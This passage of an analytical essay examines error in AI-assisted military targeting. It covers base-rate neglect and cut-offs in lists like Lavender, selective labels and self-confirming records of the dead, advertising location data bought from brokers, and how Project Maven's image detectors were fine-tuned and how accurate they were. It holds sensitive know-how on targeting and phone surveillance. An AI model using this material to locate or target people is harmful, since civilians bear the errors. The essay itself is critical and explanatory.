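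If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of civilians, the list will contain 980 civilians alongside the 16,000 fighters, so 94% of the people on it will be fighters. For that share to reach 95.2%, the list could contain at most 800 civilians, or about one in every 1,225 civilians in the territory.

An officer who hears that a system clears 99% of civilians may well assume that a flagged man is 99% likely to be a fighter. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates it with a breast scan that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those with one positive scan have it. The usual remedy is a second, different test, which in targeting is the job of the verification stage.

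Computer security has had the same problem with alarms for rare intrusions. Erbacher, at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that people still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. He recommended analysing false positives as deeply as real intrusions.

Lavender's reported 10% error is a share of the people flagged, so the figures to compare it with here are 38% and 6%, not 1% and 0.1%.

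Lowering the cut-off adds names to the list that are less likely to be correct targets than those already on it. The table shows a hypothetical model at four cut-offs, starting with the strictest.

| Fighters found | Civilians wrongly flagged | Names on the list | Fighters on the whole list | Fighters among the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | 14,098 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 16,980 | 94.2% | 69.4% |
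| 90% | 1% | 27,800 | 64.7% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 68,000 | 27.9% | 2.5% |

Moving from the second row to the third adds 10,820 names, of which 2,000 belong to fighters. The list's overall average hides how few of these additions are fighters. Even in the second row, where the list is 94% fighters, nearly a third of the last 2,882 names belong to civilians. The cut-off rule applies to each person, so staff who keep lowering the threshold until the average falls to 95% will have accepted many people whose individual probability of being a fighter is well below that. A random check of the whole list, like the one officers described for Lavender, measures only the average.

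The share of fighters on the list also falls if fighters become rarer in the population while the model and cut-off stay the same. Where only 0.5% of adults are fighters, the model in the second row produces a list that is 80% fighters instead of 94%. This could happen when an army extends a search to a quieter district, or late in a war, when many fighters are dead or have fled. Commanders who want to keep the list the same length then have to lower the cut-off when they should raise it.

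### Outcomes that nobody sees

Strikes give slower and less certain feedback than clicks. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that confirming who died can take days of monitoring communications and talking to informants, neither of which is perfectly reliable.

One of the leaked US documents in that investigation concerns Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander in Afghanistan. In October 2012, staff requested permission to kill him and rated their confidence between nine and ten out of ten. A drone then killed a man at a compound where Munib was thought to sleep. The record listed one enemy killed, with confirmation that he was Munib still pending. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that an Afghan and coalition force had killed Munib the previous day. NATO may have been disguising the drone strike, or the drone may have killed somebody else, and the documents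 do not show which.

The people whom an army decides not to attack are a separate problem. Researchers speak of selective labels when a decision determines whose outcome anyone gets to see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this through bail: if a judge detains a defendant, nobody can learn whether that person would have committed a crime or missed the trial. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such data estimates

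P(Y | x, D = 1) instead of P(Y | x)

Here Y is the outcome, x is the person's recorded features, and D = 1 is the human decision that made the outcome visible. A model trained on past strikes would estimate how often people with features x are fighters *among those whom staff chose to attack*. Staff may have decided not to attack others with the same features for a reason missing from the data, such as an informant's report that a man was a schoolteacher.

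Bail researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes because lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, and the researchers can then observe how those people behave. A lender could approve a few doubtful applicants at random to see whether they repay. An army cannot attack people at random to improve its data, but it can capture some suspects instead of killing them, and can then at least question them about who they are.

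Targeting is also harder than lending because an attack may destroy the evidence that would have identified the dead, whereas a lender learns whether each approved borrower repays or defaults. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines a closer parallel in medicine, where the treatment given to neurological patients determines whether doctors ever find out if they would have recovered. The study applies ordinary accuracy measures to cases with certain outcomes and relies on expert guesses for the rest. An army could likewise calculate one error rate for people it had firmly identified and another for those whose status was only an analyst's opinion.

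Retraining on selective labels can steadily increase a model's confidence in a mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which is easiest to picture as lending. Every applicant would repay, but 90% have one trait (x = −1) and 10% have another (x = 1). The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum, and the lender approves applicants when θ × x is at least zero.

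With any positive θ, the lender approves only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ to its maximum. The model now rates the other 90% as likely defaulters, although its training data contain no defaults by any of them. With everyone's records, the best θ would have been 0. Nobody's behaviour changes in the example, and the lender's records contain no errors.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy. For each rejected applicant, the lender estimates the lowest and highest plausible probability of repayment and trains the model against an estimate of the worst case. For a simple linear model, one round of this training lands within a fixed distance of where full information would have led:

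gap ≤ (R / γ) × average of (1 − O) × (u − l)

O is 1 if the lender saw the outcome and 0 otherwise, and u and l are the highest and lowest plausible probabilities. R limits the size of the features, and γ measures how sharply the training penalty curves. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as training with every outcome known. For targeting, the guarantee would be weak, because O would be 0 for nearly the whole population and the range from l to u would often be wide. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct.

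Predictions can also change what they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that such a prediction may make itself wrong or become self-fulfilling. For example, a model that flags men for swapping phones will miss fighters who hear about it and stop swapping them.

The case of Haji Matin, an Afghan timber trader, shows how a prediction can be self-fulfilling, although this one came from a person rather than a model. The Intercept reports that a business rival falsely told the Americans that Matin was a militant. The Americans bombed his house, killing several of his relatives, and later took over one of his lumberyards as an outpost. Matin became a formidable insurgent leader. A database that had listed him as an enemy from the start would now look right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social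 Events* (2025) makes the general point that predictions can influence events and still be well calibrated, but that good calibration does not make them desirable.

### How armies count the dead

A record can also become self-confirming when staff assume that the people they killed were fighters. In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing several officials, that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that US military doctrine does not define "military-age male".

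An anonymous official partly confirmed the practice to ProPublica, but described a narrower assumption. If people in a house were known to be making explosives or plotting an attack, all the fighting-age men there were assumed to be part of the effort. ProPublica could not establish whether the method was new, or whether it applied to all covert drone strikes or only the CIA's. Some officials had doubts, including one who complained to the Times that colleagues counted corpses without really being sure who they were (The Intercept, 2014).

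The documents on Haymaker, the campaign in which US forces hunted Munib, show how the assumption can affect a success rate. During five months in 2012, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people whom the military labelled "enemy killed in action". Only 19 intended targets died. The military's table gives a success rate of 70%, which is 19 divided by the 27 missions. The intended targets were 11% or 12% of all the dead, depending on whether the table includes them in the 155.

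Some of the others may well have been fighters. But the source who leaked the documents told The Intercept that staff labeled any man of military age an enemy unless evidence proved he was not an unlawful combatant. If the source is right, a man could be given the label without any evidence that he was a fighter.

Accounts from Gaza describe a similar practice. According to +972 Magazine, a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz investigated a claim that a division had killed 200 terrorists and found that only 10 of the dead could be verified as Hamas operatives. Both figures suggest that units often applied the label with little evidence, but neither gives the true error rate, because someone who was unarmed or unverified was not necessarily a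 civilian.

An army can keep a stricter record of militant deaths. Israeli military intelligence kept a database of named operatives and attached a piece of intelligence to each death it considered certain. In May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 operatives as dead, including 1,570 who were only "probably" dead. The army's Southern Command had estimated in late 2024, without a list of names, that about 17,000 militants had died. An official security source told +972 Magazine that the army had at first relied on commanders' word and later changed its method.

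The magazine's own headline figure, that 83% of the dead were civilians, depends on the opposite assumption. It counts everyone in the total death toll of 53,000 as a civilian except the 8,900. The magazine's intelligence sources said that the database leaves out fighters nobody could identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The death toll is probably too low as well, so the true percentage could be higher or lower. The army did not dispute the data when first asked, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect without explaining why.

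In the earlier example, 9,800 of the 25,800 people on the list were civilians. If an army attacked everyone on the list and recorded every death as a fighter's, its records would show no errors. Retraining on those records would train the model to classify people resembling the 9,800 civilians as fighters. No public evidence shows that any army has retrained a targeting model on records like these.

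Finding out who died takes staff and records. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2025, three years after its launch. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may help with a backlog, but it can't supply facts that nobody collected.

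### Do human analysts make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of targeting software can reply that people make these mistakes too. Human informants and analysts led the Americans to Haji Matin's house. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading. The 2018 paper on selective labels cites research going back to 1954 that found statistical models predict better than people. If software mistakes one civilian in ten for a fighter and analysts mistake two, refusing to use the software would lead to more civilian deaths.

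David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also questions whether the machine is to blame. He notes in Harding's article, *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors*, that Israel has given nobody independent access to its systems, and argues that humans have set the wrong rules if things are going wrong. Kahn and colleagues likewise think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

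People choose the cut-off, the definition of a fighter and the way of counting the dead, but the software affects the consequences because it applies a bad definition to an entire population at once. Separate analysts are more likely to make different mistakes, so they have a better chance of catching each other's.

A fair test would give analysts and software the same cases, the same information and the same definition of a fighter. It would include people whom neither had selected, and investigators who had seen neither set of answers would establish who was a fighter. The lists would have to be of equal length, since a shorter list can be more accurate just by leaving out the doubtful cases. The test would also need a third group, analysts working with the software, because armed forces say they use it that way.

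The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. If analysts nominate 1,000 people and get 15% wrong, they endanger 150 civilians. Software that nominates 10,000 with an error rate of 10% endangers 1,000.

Past cases cannot easily replace such a test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a human decision-maker, such as a judge, may have seen information that the algorithm never received. The recorded outcomes then come from cases the human chose partly for reasons missing from the data, and some measures of error can only be narrowed to a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading when they ignore those reasons. The earlier findings in favour of statistical models don't settle the matter for targeting either, because such comparisons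 require observable outcomes.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparison of this kind for a working targeting system. The public accounts of Lavender and SKYNET contain none. The check on Lavender did not include a group of analysts working without it, and the NSA compared its SKYNET models with one another. Armed forces may have better tests that they keep secret.

Kahn and colleagues ran a similar experiment but studied a different question. In 2025 they had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries, who had done the same task in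 2022.

In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. This is encouraging for military training, although cadets taking a survey may behave differently from officers in a war. The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The 516 trials behind it are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519), so they appear to include trials in which cadets kept an answer the AI had agreed with.

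The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong. That is a good way to measure how people respond to advice, but it cannot show whether real software or real analysts make more mistakes.

The two kinds of error can be hard to separate. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes the American missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, analysts had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

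Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials also said some staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A study comparing analysts with and without Maven would have to count Minab as an error for the group that used it, even though the wrong entry was in a database that people maintained.

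## Advertising location data as evidence for targeting

After a targeting staff has correctly identified a fighter, it still has to find him. His phone may reveal his location. The advertising industry records the positions of hundreds of millions of phones to help businesses reach customers, and armed forces can buy these records. An error of a street or an hour matters very little to advertisers, but it can cause a missile to hit the wrong house.

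### From a weather app to a government buyer

A free weather app may contain a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code from an advertising company that shows ads at the bottom of the screen. Once a user gives the app access to his location, the SDK can access it too, because phones have no separate permission for SDKs. The digital rights group EFF warns in *Developers beware ad libraries betray your users location privacy* (2026) that an app can share locations this way even if its developer never intended it.

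The SDK passes his details to an exchange, which auctions the space in a fraction of a second. To do so, it sends potential bidders a message called a bid request. IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) sets out a standard format for these messages, with fields for the app, the phone model, and even the user's year of birth and gender. Six fields matter most for location:

| Field | Content |
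|---|---|
| ifa | The advertising ID, a code that identifies the phone to advertisers |
| lat, lon | Latitude and longitude |
| type | Source of the position: the phone's location services (such as GPS), its IP address, or something the user typed in |
| accuracy | The phone's own estimate of the error, in metres |
| lastfix | Seconds since the phone established the position |

A data broker can join the auction just to collect the requests. In the FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint*, the US consumer protection agency alleges that the broker Mobilewalla kept the information even when it lost the auction, against the exchanges' rules. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer data came from exchanges between January 2018 and June 2020. In 2019, it collected more than 273 million advertising IDs with locations attached.

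The company also transferred phone locations "for government purposes", according to the complaint. One client supplied a list of advertising IDs and received thousands of coordinates for those phones, along with the times and the apps that had sent the data, including the dating app Grindr. A final FTC order now bars Mobilewalla from collecting auction data for anything except bidding, but does not bind other brokers. EFF reports that US Customs and Border Protection has acknowledged in a document that its phone tracking used data from the same auction process.

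The FTC describes a typical Mobilewalla location record as an advertising ID, a latitude, a longitude and a timestamp. The description omits the source of the position, its estimated error and its age. Without those fields, a buyer can't distinguish a fresh GPS position from a guess based on an IP address.

### Coordinates that look better than they are

IAB Tech Lab's sample request for a mobile advert shows how coordinates can look precise but be wrong. The values are only illustrative, but they place an iPhone in Los Angeles while giving coordinates in the Mojave Desert, more than 300 km away. The latitude has six decimal places, a resolution of about 11 centimetres. The sample also omits the source, accuracy and age of the position.

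Many positions come from IP addresses, which phones need to connect to the internet and which often reveal only the town. According to *A deep dive into the accuracy of IP Geolocation Databases* (2021), platforms use this method for a large share of the adverts they show. Google's *Geographical Targeting* states that Google takes the positions in its bid requests only from IP addresses, never from GPS. If Google knows only the city, it sends the coordinates of the city's centre and the radius of a circle with the same area as the city. It also limits the precision of coordinates to 0.01 degrees, or about 1.1 km from north to south.

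A bidder can tell from the radius how imprecise a position is. Without the radius, everyone in the city appears to be at the same point, which could be somebody's house. For much the same reason, IAB Tech Lab tells exchanges not to send the centre of a postal district as a phone's coordinates.

Other positions are wrong. AdExchanger's *The industry starts to rally around location data accuracy* lists coordinates with missing digits, coordinates with latitude and longitude swapped, and apps that never update a position written into their code. Some exchanges deliberately make positions less precise. According to The MediaGrid's *Geo Object*, the exchange cuts coordinates to three decimal places, or roughly 110 metres, for users who have opted out of tracking under privacy law.

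The public figures on location errors are old and come from companies that sold location services. AdExchanger's *Location inaccuracy is a bigger problem than fraud* reports that Thinknear found only 35% of adverts accurate to within 100 metres and 19% six miles off. MediaPost's *54% of location-targeted mobile ads off* reports that in a later round, one advert in ten missed by more than 60 miles. These companies gained from making competitors look bad, and the data may well have improved since.

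Even a phone that measures its own position can be off by a house or two. MarTech's *Study* describes a test in which people recorded their phones' coordinates at 150 known spots in five American cities. The phones were accurate only to within about 93 feet (28 metres). The broker X-Mode advertised its data as 70% accurate within 20 metres, according to the FTC's *X-Mode Complaint*, but stated no limit on the error in the other 30%. Neither figure comes from a war, where armies also jam and fake GPS signals.

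A circle with a radius of 28 metres covers about 2,500 square metres, or about a dozen houses on 200-square-metre plots. The location fields in a bid request also omit height, so all the flats in a tower share one position. These errors matter little to a café buying ads, because someone next door can still come in for coffee, and an ad shown to someone in another town wastes a fraction of a cent.

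### From a device to a man in a building

The advertising ID links the positions recorded for a phone. Wyden and Harrigan (2026), two members of Congress, call it the main bridge between auction data and the positions that SDKs collect directly. With enough positions under one ID, a broker can see where the phone is at night and look up the address. Some brokers also sell the names linked to advertising IDs.

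Mobilewalla's chief executive claimed in 2020 that his company identified home addresses better than competitors because it stored data for longer. The claim is plausible, because random errors largely cancel out over a hundred nights and the points cluster around one house. But a long history is much better evidence of where a phone usually is than of whether it is there now, and averaging doesn't correct an error that is the same every time.

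Phones may also reuse an old position instead of finding a new one, so the standard includes a field for the position's age. If a broker keeps the auction time but drops that field, a two-hour-old position will appear current. For an advertiser, someone who passed a shop two hours ago may still be a good prospect.

For targeting, three things have to be true before a phone's position shows that a man is in a building:

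P(phone evidence is right) = P(position is right) × P(phone is still there) × P(he has the phone)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the three are multiplied together. With invented values of 70%, 80% and 90%, the result is about 50%. To reach the 95% used as an example in the last section, three equal probabilities would each have to be about 98.3%. He might be inside by chance even if the phone evidence is wrong, but the attacker would not know that. The calculation also does not establish whether he is a lawful target.

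The last factor is easy to overestimate, because people in a war swap and share phones. Human Rights Watch cites 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions in Gaza before October 2023, about one for every two residents.

The data is even weaker as evidence that a building is empty. Collins's *Location Accuracy* found that exchange data captured less than 1% of real visits to businesses. If 30 people in a building each had an independent 1% chance of appearing in the data, there would be a 74% chance that none appeared. Collins worked for a company that measured shop visits by other means, and his figure is for shoppers, but a missing signal is poor evidence of absence in any setting. Fighters can also switch off their advertising IDs, so the people easiest to follow are likely to be those who have not tried to hide.

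### What armed forces have bought

No known public record documents a strike that relied on advertising location data. Purchases of this data are well documented. The Pentagon has acknowledged buying commercial data, but Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* says the Pentagon has not revealed how much.

In 2016, a contractor used advertising location data to show officers at the Joint Special Operations Command phones travelling from American special operations bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for US and allied forces. A letter to the Pentagon from Wyden (2026) and thirteen other members of Congress describes the demonstration and adds that the Pentagon reportedly went on to buy data from this contractor and other brokers. The letter does not mention a strike.

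AdExchanger's *How US intelligence agencies buy and use programmatic data for surveillance* describes Mike Yeagley, a contractor and a named source in journalist Byron Tau's book *Means of Control*, as an early advocate of using advertising data to find "drone targets, not audience targets". The article alleges that this was the data's purpose, but it does not identify an attack that used the data.

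Vice's *Military Unit That Conducts Drone Strikes Bought Location Data From Ordinary Apps* describes the purchase closest to a strike unit. In 2021 the 132d Wing of the Iowa Air National Guard, which flies Reaper drones, paid just over $35,000 for a year of Locate X, a tool that shows which phones were in a chosen area at a chosen time. According to an internal Department of Homeland Security document, the tool's maker, Babel Street, resold data from Venntel, which drew on 80,000 apps. The Guard said only that the tool would support its federal mission overseas. The wing could have used it for strikes, but the wing also gathers intelligence, which could explain the purchase just as well.

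The same goes for US Special Operations Command, which also bought Locate X. The Record reports that X-Mode sold data to private contractors for national security purposes, and one of its suppliers was a Muslim prayer app. Just Security writes that Special Operations Command bought the prayer app's data, but Vice connects the app to X-Mode and its contractor customers, and the command to Locate X. The Defense Intelligence Agency let staff search American phone locations without a warrant five times in two and a half years. No public evidence connects X-Mode's data or those searches with strikes.

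Iran faces the strongest allegation of using advertising location data in strikes. In April 2026, US Central Command told Congress that it had received several reports of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil" its personnel in the Middle East. The letter presents this as confirmation that adversaries were using the data for targeting, but Central Command did not say in its answer how often they targeted anyone or whether an attack followed.

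The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Iran was suspected of using advertising software to find hotels in Iraqi Kurdistan that housed American officials and contractors. Iran and allied militias hit several hotels in the region during the war, but a US official denied that data tracking had played a significant role in the attacks. Iran had other ways to find the hotels, including online reviews and Facebook posts by American personnel.

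Advertising location data is well suited to targeting a group in a fixed place such as a hotel, because the building doesn't move and the attacker doesn't need any particular person to be there. In 2024 journalists used a broker's free sample to find 12,313 phones that seemed to spend time at or near American bases and other military sites in Germany. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command have since told Congress that they disable advertising IDs on the phones they own, though the Air Force does so only from July 2026. Wyden and Harrigan suspect that troops' personal phones may be the larger problem.

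### Location from telephone networks

A telephone network must track a phone's approximate location to connect calls to it. It does not need an app or the user's permission, and it identifies the phone by its number or SIM card. A state with access to the network can therefore follow a chosen phone much more steadily than an advertiser can. However, positions calculated from phone masts are less precise and can be wrong by hundreds of metres.

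Outsiders can sometimes access mobile networks too. The Financial Times reports that before and during the early days of the Iran war, Gulf networks blocked a wave of requests for the rough locations of specific phones. The requests were sent through SS7, an old system that operators use to exchange calls and roaming information, and some could be traced to an Iranian operator. The data covers blocked requests, so it does not establish that anyone was found.

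The Israeli tool Where's Daddy? follows specific people. The officers who described Lavender to +972 said the tool alerted staff when a marked man entered a particular place, often his family home. They also said the military sometimes bombed so long after the alert that the man had already left. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that works this way, but confirmed no other technical details. The claim that it is used in strikes therefore rests on the officers' testimony. The tool tracks mobile phones, and there is no known report that it uses advertising data.

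Human Rights Watch argues that neither phone mast data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. This is clearly right for mast data, but a good GPS position outdoors can be accurate to a few metres. The greater uncertainty is then whether the target has the phone. It is much safer to use a phone alert to send a drone to look than to use it as a reason to fire, but Human Rights Watch could not document what other intelligence the military combined with the alerts.

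Israel has also used phone locations to judge how many civilians remain in an area. In October 2023 officers showed journalists a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, each coloured by how many of its residents had left. The map drew on the locations of more than a million phones, and the officers said it helped them decide what the army could do in each block and with which weapons. By then Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and the territory's only power station had stopped for lack of fuel. If people could not charge their phones, a block could appear to be emptying while its residents were still at home.

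## Commercial image, face and speech models in military intelligence

A phone's position shows analysts only where to look. To find out who or what is there, they use drone video, checkpoint cameras and intercepted calls. Armed forces collect far more footage and audio than their staff can watch or listen to. Companies had already built software for customers with a milder version of this problem, such as thousands of holiday photographs or videos without captions. Armed forces have retrained some of that software and used some of it unchanged.

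The commercial objective is less of an obstacle for image, face and speech models than for those that select adverts or rank feeds. Developers train recognition models to label images or transcribe speech correctly, and intelligence analysts want the same thing. Errors come mostly from a model's training images and recordings, and from how people use its output, even when that output is correct.

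### Retraining an image model

An image-recognition network passes a picture through a series of layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to shapes such as wheels, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(label k) = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here sₖ is the score for label k, and n is the number of labels. In pre-training, the first and longest round of training, developers adjust the network to give the correct label a high probability across a huge set of labelled photographs.

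An army that wants to find vehicles in drone video can start from such a network and adapt it:

1. Developers remove the last layer, whose labels may be dog breeds and kitchen appliances, and add a new one for labels such as person, vehicle and building.
2. People label military images, usually by drawing a box around each object and naming it.
3. Developers train the network again on these images, which is known as fine-tuning.
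4. They choose a new cut-off for marking an object on the analyst's screen.

The third step largely determines how much of the commercial model remains. ResNet-50, a network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, reduces a picture to 2,048 numbers before its last layer. A new last layer for three labels has 2,048 × 3 + 3 = 6,147 adjustable values, while the layers beneath it have about 23.5 million. If developers freeze the lower layers, they retrain less than 0.03% of the network, and it can only tell objects apart by features it learned from ordinary photographs. If they retrain every layer, the whole network can adapt to the military images, but they need many more of them.

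According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, the training data for this US military project included at least 4 million images of military objects that people had labelled. That is about three times as many images as in the standard version of ImageNet, the collection on which developers have pre-trained many image models. A detector fine-tuned on that many military images may retain fairly little from the civilian model it started as.

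Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that a commercial model's weaknesses can carry over to a military version. Their example is a self-driving car's vision system that developers adapt to recognise military aircraft. Because the best commercial and academic models are few and often public, an enemy can download the original and look for images that fool it. Fine-tuning changes only a small part of the network, they argue, so the same images would probably fool the military version. This argument is convincing for a network with frozen layers but less so for one that developers have retrained throughout. The paper is conceptual and does not test the attack on a military system.

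The cut-off also has to change because drone video contains far more images than a photo album. Suppose the software wrongly marks an object in one of every thousand empty images. In a photo album, that puts an occasional picture in the wrong folder. Drone video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames an hour, so the same error rate produces 108 false alarms an hour over empty desert. Developers can require an object to appear in several frames in a row, which removes brief errors but not persistent ones, such as a rock that looks like a car in every frame.

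### What changes between a phone camera and a drone

People usually take photographs from eye level, in decent light, with the subject near the middle. From a drone overhead, a person appears as a head, shoulders and a shadow, and a lorry as a rectangle. The network's training data may contain no images of either from that angle.

Objects also become very small. For a camera pointing straight down,

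metres per pixel = 2 × height × tan(field of view / 2) / pixels across

On a drone at 3,000 metres, a camera with a 10-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers about 27 centimetres per pixel. At that scale, a car is about 16 pixels long and a person's shoulders are two pixels wide. Zooming in to one degree makes the shoulders 18 pixels wide, but the camera then covers a strip only 52 metres wide. A model fine-tuned on close views may fail on wide ones, even with the same drone, camera and town.

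Snow hides the edges and colours that a network uses to recognise a tank, and dust or haze blurs them. At night a drone may switch to an infrared camera, which shows heat, so a lorry with a warm engine looks quite different from one that has been parked for hours.

Distribution shift can happen by accident, but in war the enemy also causes it on purpose, with nets, tarpaulins, inflatable tanks and weapons on civilian trucks.

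The probability formula is especially unreliable for unfamiliar objects because the probabilities always add up to 100%, even when none of the labels is right. Suppose a network with three labels processes its first image of an irrigation rig and gives it a score of 4 for "rocket launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "building". The formula turns these scores into 94%, 5% and 2% (rounded). The 94% means only that the rig looks much more like a launcher than like a truck or a building. Developers can add a label for everything else or train the network to withhold a label when it is unsure, but they have to foresee roughly what objects will appear in the images.

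### Google's part in Project Maven

According to Newsmax, the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the team received money from Congress within two months. That December, after six months' work, the team took its first algorithm to the Middle East to recognise objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones.

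Google was the original AI contractor. When its role became public in March 2018, the company said it was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free toolkit for building neural networks, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage. It said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive use only. TensorFlow cannot recognise a truck until someone has used it to train a network. Google's staff also helped with the work, but there is no known public record of the company handing over the trained model behind a consumer product such as Google Photos.

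More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and several engineers resigned, despite the company's assurance about non-offensive use. That assurance described Google's part of the process more accurately than the result, because an image that a person reviews can still lead to a strike. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it has since removed that restriction.

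Palantir replaced Google. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) places this after Google left in 2018, while Newsmax dates it to 2024. The 2024 date is too late for Palantir's arrival, but it matches a $480 million contract the US Army gave the company for the Maven Smart System in May of that year.

"Maven" now refers both to the detection algorithms, which several contractors trained to mark objects in images and video, and to the Maven Smart System, which shows those detections on one screen with other intelligence. By 2026 the Maven Smart System also included a chat model. The early accuracy figures and the study of Somalia below concern the detection algorithms.

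### How often the detections were right

Published figures for Maven range from below 10% to about 80%. Several come from *Project Maven*, a 2026 history by the reporter Katrina Manson. Tech Policy Press interviewed her about the book, and Lawfare and *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relay its findings. The only direct comparison with people comes from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article.

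| Conditions | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, a week into the first trials, around December 2017 | About 80% accurate on people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Early use by special operations forces | More than half of detections wrong | Lawfare, on Manson's book |
| First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny, on Manson's book |
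| XVIII Airborne Corps, tanks, reported in 2024 | Maven about 60%, and below 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | Manson, Bloomberg |

The figures do not form a trend, because the conditions differ and "accuracy" can mean at least two things. Precision is the share of the software's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A detector that marks every person and every bush as a person has perfect recall but very low precision. "More than half of detections wrong" describes precision, but the 80% could be precision, recall or a mixture of the two.

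Early users had mixed experiences. Lawfare reports that one group of special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them learn that it could sometimes be useful, and during a live raid an algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Maven's use grew to more than 60 sites in 2018.

A detector that is less accurate than a person can still help that person. Out of 100 tanks, the soldiers in the 2024 comparison would miss 16. If Maven's errors were independent of theirs, it would find about 60% of those 16, and together they would miss six or seven. The gain is probably smaller in practice because a tank under snow is hard for both to spot. The soldiers would also have to dismiss Maven's false detections, which takes a moment each in an archive search but may take too long during a raid.

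No newer public comparison of Maven with human analysts is known. Image recognition has improved a great deal since these models were built, so the figures are weak evidence of the current version's accuracy.

### The vehicle at Barisha

Manson's book also revealed Maven's part in the October 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) retells the episode alongside a survivor's account in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

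The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It also blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

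If Barakat is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, so better accuracy would not have saved the men. A detector that finds more vehicles also shows more of them to a commander, who may have only seconds to work out who is inside. Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes further than his account supports. The software drew attention to the vehicle, but Shabibi does not explain what else the commander knew or why he judged it a threat.

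### Civilian deaths in Somalia

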